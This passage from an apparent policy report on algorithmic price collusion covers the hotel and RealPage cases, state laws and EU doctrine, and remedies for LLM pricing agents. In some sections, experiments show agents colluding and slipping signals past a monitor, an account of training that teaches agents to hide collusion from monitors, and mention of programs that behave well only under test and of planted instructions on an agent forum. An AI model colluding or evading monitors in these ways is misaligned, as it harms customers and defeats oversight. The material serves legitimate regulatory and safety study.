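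### Law or pleaded facts?

Arnold & Porter argues that the two appeals courts applied compatible law to different cases. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and they had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to set another's prices or that hotels had to accept its recommendations. The Atlantic City guests alleged an agreement among the hotels, pooled data and pressure to follow the recommendations.

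That explains most of the difference, but not all of it. The New Jersey judge read the same Atlantic City complaint as the Third Circuit and concluded that it did not allege that Cendyn "pooled or otherwise commingled" the hotels' data. The judge wanted more detail about how the algorithm used the data, but the Third Circuit held that guests could not be expected to explain secret software before discovery. Courts that agree on the law can therefore still disagree about how much a customer has to know before seeing any evidence.

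Critics also dispute the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Las Vegas complaint. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, said the guests had alleged that the software used the hotels' non-public pricing information to make recommendations. That allegation does not necessarily contradict the court's remark, which concerned sharing between competitors, because the software might use each hotel's private data to price only that hotel's rooms. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

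The Third Circuit assumed that the guests' allegations were true and made no finding about how Rainmaker works. If discovery shows that Cendyn kept the hotels' data apart, the case will look much more like *Gibson*. The court sent the case back to New Jersey for further proceedings, but *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review.

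### The same spreadsheet

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit where liability would end. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, retailers by buying the same market survey, or manufacturers by using the same program to forecast demand.

The court agreed that using the same software should not be illegal in itself. It treated Rainmaker differently because the hotels allegedly sent private data to the hub and received it back as recommended prices, each confident that the others would not undercut those prices. Ten petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet separately learn nothing from it about each other. The court quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if a man named Bob may not collect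 confidential pricing plans from every seller in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

This answer works well for pooled data, but the objection is harder to meet when competitors share only a formula. Suppose the formula sets every petrol station's price to match the highest within a mile. The stations' prices may rise together even though they share no private data. The rent study by Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among users of LRO, which relied less on private data than RealPage's other main product. If the stations agreed with each other to adopt the formula, that agreement would form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and Harrington's test could help to reveal it. If each station adopted the formula independently, customers would have little basis for a claim under the Third Circuit's reasoning.

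### What RealPage may still do with landlords' data

The most detailed American restriction on a common intermediary is the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage. The department sued in 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data and align their pricing by using RealPage's software. The two sides filed their terms in November 2025 as the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), without any admission by RealPage. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

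The judgment sets different rules for recommending a rent and for training the models that help to calculate it. When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public data, but not private data from other owners' buildings. For example, if another landlord across the street advertises a flat at $2,000, the software may use that figure, but not the $1,850 rent in the building's last signed lease or the fact that 12 of its flats are empty. Averaging or anonymising such private data doesn't make it acceptable for recommending a rent.

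Public data includes the asking price, discounts, amenities and availability that a landlord describes to a person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. Information in a landlord's email to RealPage is not public unless the general public can also easily get it.

Training teaches a model general patterns, such as how often tenants renew after a rent increase. RealPage may train its models on other owners' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Without the second condition, RealPage could train on a two-year lease signed 13 months ago, which still shows what the tenant pays today. Copies of records that are at least 16 months old count as inactive. The Justice Department explains that most leases last a year and only about 7% are longer.

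Even when data on other owners' rents is old, RealPage may use it in only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer that the landlord has already approved. RealPage may not use the data to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors. Its three existing models are allowed to reflect differences between states but nothing more local, and any new model trained on private data is allowed to reflect only nationwide effects.

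There are two exceptions to the ban on using rivals' private data in recommendations:

- **New buildings.** A building with less than two years of records may borrow data from another owner's building if its own landlord has nothing comparable. The data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing buildings.
- **Old surveys.** RealPage may make limited use of surveys of landlords from before 30 September 2024, but it may not conduct new ones.

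The terms also change features that could raise rents or bring them closer together.

| Feature | How it could affect rents | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor and ceiling | Recommendations could exceed a ceiling derived from rivals' rents but not fall below the floor | Landlords must be able to let them go as far below the floor as they go above the ceiling |
| Limits on daily changes | Rents could rise faster than they fell | The limit must be the same in both directions, and the landlord sets it |
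| Automatic acceptance | Recommended rents took effect without review | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Target number of leases | A lower target makes flats scarcer and raises the recommended rent | RealPage may not lower the target |
| Rule for full buildings | The software raised rents once a building reached its target, using rivals' data | It may use only the building's own data |
| Overrides | Obstacles or rewards encouraged landlords to accept recommendations | RealPage may not obstruct overrides or reward acceptance |

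For example, with a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200, if recommendations can go 5% above the ceiling, to $2,310, RealPage must give the landlord the option of letting them go 5% below the floor, to $1,710. This removes a rule that stopped the software from recommending $1,710, but it doesn't force anyone to charge that amount.

A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and appointed by the court will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four.

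### Gaps in the RealPage judgment

The limits on training data are better at hiding current conditions than at removing the effects of past coordination. Suppose every landlord in a city raised rents by 8% a few years ago because the software recommended it, and few tenants moved because they could find nothing cheaper nearby. A model trained on those renewals could learn that an 8% increase loses few tenants, and it would then recommend large increases to landlords who no longer share current data. Waiting 12 months before using the records does not correct this, because they come from a market where every landlord raised rents and don't measure how tenants would respond if one landlord did so alone.

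The geographic limit has a smaller gap. The Justice Department accepted state-level effects because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets identified in its complaint. But the judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, and the District is only part of the Washington metropolitan area, so effects specific to the District would cover only part of a single rental market.

When a building has too few records, RealPage can use a synthetic curve, a made-up estimate of supply or demand that contains no private data. The judgment prohibits it from using the same curve for competing buildings in the same metropolitan area. This provision goes further than the others because it restricts a shared pricing rule even though no data passes between the landlords. The restriction is narrow, since RealPage can still use the same three trained models for all of its clients.

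The judgment binds RealPage and anyone who knowingly works with it to break the terms, but not other software companies. States that had joined the federal lawsuit continued their own case, arguing that the federal deal did not settle their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Private lawsuits by renters against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators ended separately in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee approved in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements equal about a quarter of what Calder-Wang and Kim estimated coordination cost renters in 2019 alone.

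### Restrictions on the landlords

The authorities also pursued landlords, because a provider can't pool data that its clients refuse to supply. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge entered the judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Greystar, one of the largest American landlords, settled with several states for the same amount the year before, WSOC-TV reports.

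Another *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July 2026, sets out such a restriction for Willow Bridge, which manages buildings for competing owners and has its own pricing software. That software may not pool private data from buildings with different owners, even if Willow Bridge manages them all. Willow Bridge also may not agree with another owner or manager, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. Limits on data alone would not cover this kind of agreement to adopt software, which Harrington's test is meant to identify.

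Willow Bridge may not use outside software trained on other owners' private data of any age, unless the software meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. It must also get a certificate of compliance from any other provider. The definition of pricing software excludes general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel, which partly answers the spreadsheet objection.

Under the same document, information is not private merely because a third party sells it by subscription. The European Commission's test is stricter because information counts as public only if customers can obtain it as easily and cheaply as competitors can. A rent database that costs $50,000 a year could be public under the Willow Bridge terms but not under the Commission's guidelines.

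### Laws in California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or other commercial term. The definition covers public as well as private data, so software that reads rivals' prices from their websites can qualify.

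The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm in only two situations. One is when the algorithm is part of an agreement that restrains trade, which California's antitrust law already prohibited. The other is when someone who uses or distributes the algorithm coerces another person into adopting the price or term it recommends. A plaintiff who shows coercion does not have to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors. If Cendyn had threatened to cut off hotels that overrode too many recommendations, a guest could argue that this was coercion even if the hotels had never agreed on anything. Scoring hotels on their overrides would be a weaker case of coercion, because a hotel might ignore its score.

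AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust law. The complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it does not have to contain facts that tend to exclude independent action. This may help plaintiffs less in federal courts, which apply their own rules to complaints. In state courts, cases that would fail under a strict reading of *Twombly* could reach discovery.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to residential rents but is stricter within that market. It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes the information by computer, and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents using such recommendations. A provider may not knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing,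 including by running or licensing the software.

The New York law makes no exception for public data or for data over a year old, so software that the RealPage judgment permits could still be illegal in New York. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech by prohibiting advice that draws on public information. The objection has some merit as policy, because a landlord that checks advertised rents before setting its own is competing normally. But New York's legislators were concerned with landlords hiring an adviser that also advises their rivals, which is different from checking rivals' rents by hand.

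### Collective dominance in Europe

Under Article 101, European law can already hold a common intermediary liable for knowingly helping its clients collude, even if it doesn't compete with them. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on a consulting firm that had organised meetings and kept records for cartels of chemical producers, although it sold no chemicals itself. *Eturas* shows when an intermediary's clients may be liable.

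Another option is Article 102, which prohibits one or more firms from abusing a dominant position. Firms that are each too small to dominate a market can be collectively dominant if they act as one in it, even without an agreement. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 102, published in September 2026, treat shared pricing algorithms as relevant to whether firms are collectively dominant.

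In *Airtours* (2002), a case about a merger of British package-holiday companies, an EU court set three conditions for firms to sustain tacit coordination. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the common policy, firms that depart from it must have reason to fear retaliation, and customers and outside competitors must be unable to undo the results. A shared program that tracks every rival's price and responds within minutes makes the first two conditions easier to meet. Whether outsiders can undercut the group still depends on the market.

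Collective dominance addresses only some tacit collusion, because dominance is illegal only when firms abuse it. If the dominant firms drive out a newcomer, for example by selling below cost in the one district it serves, the Commission has a familiar kind of case. If they only charge high prices, it has to show that the prices are unfair. Authorities rarely try this because they would have to decide what a fair price would have been. Posner objected to banning tacit collusion in the United States for the same reason. The guidelines may therefore do more to protect new competitors than to lower prices directly.

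### A provider that hosts agents for several rivals

Suppose one provider runs the agents for all three vending machines in the earlier examples. In one version, the provider lets the agents share notes, so each agent can use its rivals' sales figures and planned prices. In the other, the provider keeps each client's data separate, and the agents share only a language model and the prices on display. The table gives a judgement about how each rule would apply, not settled law.

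| Rule | Agents share clients' private data | Agents see only displayed prices |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Probably covered if clients know of the sharing and rely on it | Probably not covered, unless the clients agreed to adopt the agents |
| RealPage judgment | Covers only RealPage's rental products | Covers only RealPage's rental products, and mostly allows this |
| California's AB 325 | Covered if there is an agreement or coercion | The same |
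| New York's rent law | Does not cover drinks, but would cover rents | Does not cover drinks, but could cover rents |
| EU Article 101 | Probably covered if clients know, and the provider may be liable too | Probably not covered without contact or an agreement |
| EU Article 102 | Covered only if the firms are collectively dominant and abuse their position | The same |

The clients' knowledge could be the hardest point to prove in the first version. The Atlantic City guests alleged that every hotel understood what happened to its data. A small shop that rents an AI agent may not know whether the provider lets the agent learn from its competitors' accounts. Without that knowledge, the shops have no common plan, and an American court might find no agreement among them. Only the provider would then know that it was coordinating prices, and Section 1 does not cover a company that acts alone.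 AB 325 would not help unless the provider had also coerced someone. A law that required providers to keep competing clients' private data apart, whatever the clients knew, would cover this case.

Such a law could borrow several terms from the RealPage judgment. When an agent sets a price, the provider could use displayed prices but not a competitor's private sales, stock, instructions or notes. Instructions are on this list because the RealPage judgment treats a landlord's software settings and pricing strategy as sensitive information, and an LLM agent's prompt contains both. The provider would also have to leave each client free to override its agent.

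A twelve-month age limit on data suits flats with yearly leases, but it would be far too strict for the price of a bottle of water if the only aim were to hide current conditions. Twelve months might still be too short to stop a model from learning pricing patterns from a period when prices were high everywhere. A regulator would address that problem better by testing the model's recommendations than by setting a longer waiting period.

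## Monitoring messages, instructing agents and auditing results

Someone could read the agents' messages and step in when they start to collude, the agents' principals could instruct them not to collude, or a regulator could test how a pricing model behaves. These measures would let agents keep exchanging useful messages, such as delivery dates. However, somebody must be able to see the messages for monitoring to work, the instructions for instructing agents to work, and the costs and sales behind a price for testing to work.

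### An overseer in the metals auction

Agrawal and colleagues repeated their metals auction, in which sellers could message one another, but this time added an overseer. They also added a warning to the sellers' prompts that the exchange was monitoring their communications and would revoke the licence of any seller it caught colluding. In each round, a language model read all the sellers' messages and scored them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). Once it gave a 4, no seller could send a message longer than five characters for the rest of the session.

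In two other versions, the prompt included a message in which the seller's chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of the agent's closed trades and would decommission the agent if its margins were not healthy. The last two columns are rough estimates from average prices and profits.

| | Average trade price (95% interval) | Trades per session | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
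| No overseer, no pressure | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 43 | $410 |
| Overseer | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | 58 | $800 |
| Pressure | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 23 | $90 |
| Overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | 28 | $110 |

Without pressure, the overseer lowered the average price by $4.28 and roughly doubled the buyers' gain. The resulting price was slightly below the $87.71 that sellers got when they could not send messages, though the difference could be due to chance. Monitoring therefore worked about as well as blocking messages.

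But the overseer nearly closed the channel. The sellers openly discussed prices at the start, and the overseer soon limited their messages to five characters. The experiment did not separate the effects of the warning, the threat to licences and the limit, so it can't show whether monitoring would work if the channel stayed open. Even under the limit, sellers kept sending symbols such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues read as proposals to hold or lower prices. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

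Pressure from the chief executive eliminated the overseer's effect. The executive rewarded a high average price, so a seller that turned down every low bid could look successful even if it sold very little. Each seller could follow this incentive without coordinating with the others, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the high prices may not reflect collusion. An overseer who reads only messages can't correct a principal who rewards high prices, so an investigator should also look at the agent's targets.

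### Who can read the messages

The overseer in the experiment could see every message and restrict every seller, but few real overseers could do both. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems by who governs the agents. A firm that runs all the agents can control them itself. If several firms' agents meet in a marketplace with agreed rules, the marketplace's operator could read messages sent through it and suspend an agent. On the open internet, where agents can email anyone, no single authority governs them all. Each firm could read its own agent's email but not messages between two rivals' agents.

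Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may overwhelm human oversight before people can intervene, so software would have to read most of the messages. But software can miss a lot, as the classifier in Li and colleagues' vending study did.

A firm may not want to look hard for collusion among its agents, because a cartel raises its profits. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem among people by offering leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. In that paper, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest that platforms offer agents the same deal, with full immunity for the first to report and less for later ones. If an agent then emailed a price proposal to three rivals, each rival would have evidence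 of collusion and a reason to report it.

Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to be especially effective against tacit collusion. This seems doubtful, because an agent that has only followed a rival's prices can report little that the platform can't already see.

### How training can spoil a monitor

Idowu and colleagues note that language models can also hide signals to one another in ordinary text. A developer who uses a monitor's warnings to train an agent can make the agent more likely to evade the monitor.

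Suppose an agent can earn $10 a day by openly agreeing on prices with a rival, $9 by agreeing through hints that the monitor misses, and $6 by competing. The developer wants the agent to compete, so it deducts $8 from the agent's training reward whenever the monitor flags a message. This reduces the value of open agreement to $2 but leaves hints at $9, so training will favour hints over competition, even though nobody intended this.

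The monitor will then report no collusion, and the developer can't tell from its reports whether the agent has stopped colluding or become harder to catch. A developer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the warnings stop can cause the same problem without any training. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models learned to defeat the system supervising them instead of doing what their developers wanted.

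A firm can reduce this risk by using the warnings only to start investigations, or by checking the first monitor against a second one that is kept out of training. A monitor that agents can evade may still be useful. When people in a laboratory market faced sanctions for forming cartels, they switched to hints, which seemed to work less well than open agreements.

### Telling agents not to collude

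Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion but did not explain how. They ran each pairing five times. The table shows the average price compared with the competitive price.

| Sellers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 57% above | 29% below |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 36% above | 28% below |
| Two short-sighted agents | 29% below | 30% below |
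| One with data on its rival's prices, one without | 42% above | 2% below |

The instruction lowered prices too far. Two patient agents charged about $1.04 for a product that cost $1.00 to supply, so they earned almost nothing. Customers would benefit at first, but a shop with rent to pay could not survive on that margin, and few firms would keep the instruction voluntarily. GPT-5-mini may have treated it as an order to charge very little, just as it seemed to associate the word "patient" with high prices.

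Other experiments with written warnings had weaker results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in the same two-seller market. It used the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment, one stressing profitability and the other mentioning that undercutting increases sales volume.

One measure was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. Another left the prompt alone but reduced the profit that each agent saw:

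**reported profit = actual profit − (chance of detection × accumulated overcharge)**

Each period, the program subtracted a penalty from a seller's profit, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge. For example, a 10% chance and a $20 overcharge led to a $2 penalty. The chance rose with the average market price, and the overcharge grew while the seller charged more than the competitive price. The agents did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a penalty.

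The last measure added a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding a seller lowered the competitive price to about $1.38.

| Measure | Average price, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 |
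| Random seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, and the penalty removed most of it. In the last 50 periods, the penalty took less than 5% of these sellers' profits on average. Garra based the penalty on a model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not.

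The penalty would be much harder to use in a real market, because Garra's program had the competitive and monopoly prices, while a regulator would have to estimate them. If its estimate of the competitive price were too low, it would punish sellers for competing. The random seller had the largest effect, but some of that effect came from ordinary competition, since customers had another place to buy. Garra ran each combination only seven times with one model, so the ranking is tentative.

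### Published rules with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with rules that a program enforced. Their agents chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In such a market, two firms can collude by specialising in different products. The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected in the one-period Nash equilibrium.

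They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions:

| | Average rating | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% of runs |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

The written ban covered colluding, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It included a notice that someone might monitor the agents, but nothing happened to agents that disobeyed.

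In the third condition, a program calculated warning signs from the published quantities without using a language model. A firm that showed signs of collusion first received a warning. It then faced fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. In every round, each agent read a notice with its status and advice on how to clear its record. A firm with two clean rounds earned a credit that could reduce a penalty.

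Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a condition. Sanctions deter collusion if the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If a firm earns 10 by colluding and 4 otherwise, and the chance of a sanction is one in four, the sanction has to cost at least 24.

Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents obey them. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. A real regulator would need to act as quickly and as often, but courts rarely take away a firm's entire profit within a few rounds of a suspected offence.

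The ratings probably overstate the benefit to customers as well. The program punished specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to rate the runs. The notices also told agents to diversify. The results show that agents will diversify when it pays, but the agents might still find another way to keep output low. If each firm makes a different product more cheaply, forcing both firms to make both products could even raise costs. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

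The written ban is harder to explain, because GPT-5 Mini responded very differently to Keppo and colleagues' instruction. In pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the ban. The two instructions were worded differently and used in different markets, and an agent may recognise collusion more easily in a high price than in a decision to specialise in its cheapest product. A regulator therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one market will work in another.

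### Who would check a private prompt?

Keppo and colleagues doubt that authorities could verify that firms had instructed their agents not to collude, and point out that firms may have no incentive to give such instructions. A firm could show an inspector one prompt and run its agent on another. It could also leave the prompt unchanged while the agent filled its notes with plans to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues inserted such plans into an agent's notes, its prices rose.

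The company that runs the language model is better placed to check because it receives the full text that the agent acts on. It could store a digital fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. An inspector could then confirm that the firm was still using the approved prompt, and the provider would not have to keep a readable copy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used such fingerprints for their published rules.

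A fingerprint can't show that a prompt is harmless. Both prompts Garra used looked innocent, yet without any intervention one led to prices 33 cents higher than the other. Inspecting prompts would catch a firm that told its agent to match rivals' price increases, or one that threatened to shut the agent down over low margins. But an inspector would have to run the agent and watch its prices to find out what an innocent-looking prompt does.

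Routinely inspecting every shop's prompts would be expensive and would expose business plans. Inspection makes more sense for firms that have already broken the law. The RealPage settlement provides for a court-appointed monitor, and a similar monitor could check the prompts, notes and targets of a firm whose agent had joined a cartel.

### Prohibiting algorithms that punish price cuts

In 2018 Harrington proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal even if nobody had communicated. Courts look for communication partly because they can't directly observe why a manager set high prices, but they can examine a pricing program. An investigator could read its code, or feed it different market conditions and record the prices it set, to look for a rule that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones.

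Suppose an agent sells bottled water at $2.15 and the investigator tells it that a rival has just cut its price to $2.00. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, an agent that maximizes only today's profit will charge $1.99. If it charges $1.55 instead, it is giving up profit today, perhaps to punish the rival for the cut. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are a more careful version of this test.

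Harrington expected such a ban to preserve most of the benefits of pricing software. A program can estimate demand, respond to cost changes or clear unsold stock without trying to influence its rivals' future prices.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that investigators could reliably find the prohibited rules by reading a program's code. Experts would need a lot of time, and doing so might reveal trade secrets. If the program is a neural network, the kind of system behind an LLM agent, its code is little help in predicting how it will behave. Testing the program on market data avoids that problem, but nobody can try every combination of costs, demand and past prices. A firm might even design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

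Some of these problems are manageable. An investigator who only wants to know how an agent responds to rivals can vary the rivals' prices and hold other conditions constant. If the agent is an LLM, the investigator would also need its notes and would have to repeat each test.

False alarms are a more serious problem if an authority tests every program. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs punish price cuts, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test will flag 45 guilty programs and 95 innocent ones. If the authority tests only suspicious markets, and half the programs there punish price cuts, nine out of ten flagged programs will be guilty. A failed test could therefore support a case in a suspicious market, but in a random check it should only start an investigation.

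### Could the seller have earned more?

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses a seller's actual sales and does not require its code. It tests whether the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to its rivals' prices. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Group the seller's records by the price it charged.
2. For each group, estimate what the seller would have earned at every other price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.
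3. Add up the extra profit from replacing each price with the best alternative.
4. Divide the total by the number of periods.

The result is the seller's calibrated regret. A seller that is still learning will have some regret, but it should shrink towards zero over time. A cartel member keeps turning down profitable price cuts, so its regret stays high.

Suppose three vending machines sell identical bottles that cost $1.50, and 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. One of them could have sold 90 bottles and earned $57.60 by charging $2.14. Its regret is the difference, $38.10 a day. If all three charge $1.51, each earns 30 cents a day, but none could earn more by changing its price alone, so their regret is zero.

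Grouping the records by price prevents one form of evasion. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them $0.30 and charges everyone else $0.66, matching a colluding rival's price. No single price for all customers would have earned more, so an audit that checks only for a better single price would find nothing wrong. But an auditor who looks only at the offers made at $0.66 finds that $0.60 would have been more profitable.

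The auditor also has to know how many bottles the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues propose that the pricing program occasionally try other prices at random and record the probability of choosing each one. If it had a one-in-fifty chance of charging $2.14 on any day, the auditor would count each day at that price fifty times. These experiments cost the seller a little profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a program have some chance of choosing every price. The auditor instead assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass by collecting too little data.

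### Ways to pass or fail the audit unfairly

A seller can pass by pretending its costs are higher than they are. If the regulator knows only that a bottle costs somewhere between $1 and $2.20, it has to consider whether any cost in that range would justify charging $2.15. A cost of $2.14 would, because a seller that cut its price to $2.14 would earn nothing, so all three cartel members would pass.

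Supplier invoices would expose this trick for bottled water, but an airline could more easily dispute the cost of one more passenger. When sellers enter their costs into a marketplace's pricing software, Hartline and colleagues suggest checking whether the prices are competitive for those costs. An auditor could do the same with an LLM agent whose prompt includes its costs.

Honest sellers can also fail the audit. The GPT-5-mini agents that charged $2.31 would have high regret even if they had only misjudged the market. So would the agents that charged $1.05, even though their low price benefited customers. Hartline and colleagues accept that some sellers will fail without having colluded, because firms can use known algorithms that pass. That is reasonable to expect of a large airline but harsh for a small shop. The regulator could at least count regret only where a lower price would have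 earned more, which would spare sellers that charge too little.

The audit can also miss sellers that benefit from a rival's high prices. If one agent keeps its price high and another chooses the most profitable price just below it, the second has no regret and passes the audit, while the first fails even though it may earn less. This outcome is defensible because the second agent is doing what a competitive seller should do, but customers may still be paying too much.

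### Judging prices instead of communication

Kaplow would go further and make coordinated high prices illegal however sellers achieved them. *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (Kaplow, 2011) compares this approach with a ban on certain communications. In an interview published in Harvard Law School's *Fixing Price Fixing*, Kaplow says the question should be whether firms acted "in a coordinated manner to increase prices". If firms hide their messages well, courts have to infer from prices and other indirect evidence that the messages existed. Kaplow thinks courts should instead use that evidence to judge the harm directly.

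A ban on communication may also miss the most stable cartels, whose members can coordinate without talking. Kaplow argues in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* that the direct approach targets more harmful situations and does less to discourage legitimate conduct. This argument is stronger for AI agents, which may need to exchange messages only briefly, if at all.

*Objective and Subjective Theories of Concerted Action*, which Sokol summarises, defends the usual emphasis on communication. It points out that rivals often need to communicate to coordinate prices, and that Kaplow does not fully define an illegal agreement. A ban on discussing prices with rivals is also easy to follow, because a manager can tell an agent not to email competitors about prices without knowing what the competitive price is.

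Posner worried that sellers under a rule like Kaplow's would not know which prices were safe. In *Price-Fixing Policy*, Kaplow (2018) weighs this chilling effect against the benefit of deterring cartels. The balance depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. A court would learn much more from logs of an agent's prices, random price experiments and responses to simulated price cuts than from parallel price increases.

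Sethi (2026) also argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the reasons for tolerating tacit collusion between people do not apply to algorithms. The argument is most convincing for programs that investigators can test repeatedly under controlled conditions. It is less convincing for an LLM agent whose provider has replaced the model since the suspicious prices appeared, because the old version may no longer be available to test.

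As a remedy, a court could order a firm to use a pricing program with low regret and pay for regular audits. The court could also award damages to take away the profit from past overcharges, but it would have to estimate the competitive price to calculate them.

The order should bind the principal rather than a particular agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could slightly modify a punished agent and release it under a new name. If the firm has to pay the damages and pass the audits whichever agent it uses, it gains nothing from the change.

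## What is lost when agents may not communicate

The simplest way to stop agents from colluding by message is to forbid agents of different firms to exchange messages. In the vending simulations that Li and colleagues studied, a ban would have stopped about 2,250 routine emails as well as the roughly 68 that involved collusion. These numbers overstate the loss, since agents kept less than a third of the promises in their neutral emails, and one accepted cartel proposal can do more damage than many routine emails do good. But messages also let agents do useful things that they can't do by watching prices.

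### What useful messages do

Bargaining can produce sales that wouldn't happen at list prices. Suppose an office wants 500 bottles of water a month and would pay up to $1.90 each. The nearest seller buys them for $1.50 and lists them at $2.15. The office won't buy at the list price, but if their agents agree on $1.70, the office and the seller each gain 20 cents a bottle, or $2,400 a year between them. Bargaining can also weaken a cartel, because rivals may never notice a private discount. A communication ban that covered buyers' agents would therefore remove one way for cartel members to cheat.

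Rivals have good reasons to talk. The codebook that Li and colleagues used to sort emails includes an example in which two vending agents split a 500-can order to pay $1.45 a can instead of $1.80. Sellers also need common formats for offers, payments and proof of identity, so that a buyer's agent can compare all the sellers.

Warnings are most useful when they reach competitors too. Reid and colleagues describe a risk assessment of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. An agent that spots such an attack could warn every other agent on the forum, including those working for its principal's rivals.

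Agents that share a limited resource may need to discuss how to divide it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that shares a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent gains by using the service freely, but when they all do, the credits run out long before the end of the day.

### How antitrust law protects cooperation

American courts protect such cooperation mainly through the doctrine of ancillary restraints. William Howard Taft, then an appeals court judge, set it out in 1898 when he ruled against the Addyston Pipe cartel. A restraint is ancillary if it serves a legitimate transaction or venture and goes no further than reasonably necessary. For example, a baker who sells a shop may promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise the buyer would pay much less. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason, so a restraint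 can still be illegal if it does more harm than good. A naked restraint, which serves no purpose except to limit competition, is usually illegal per se.

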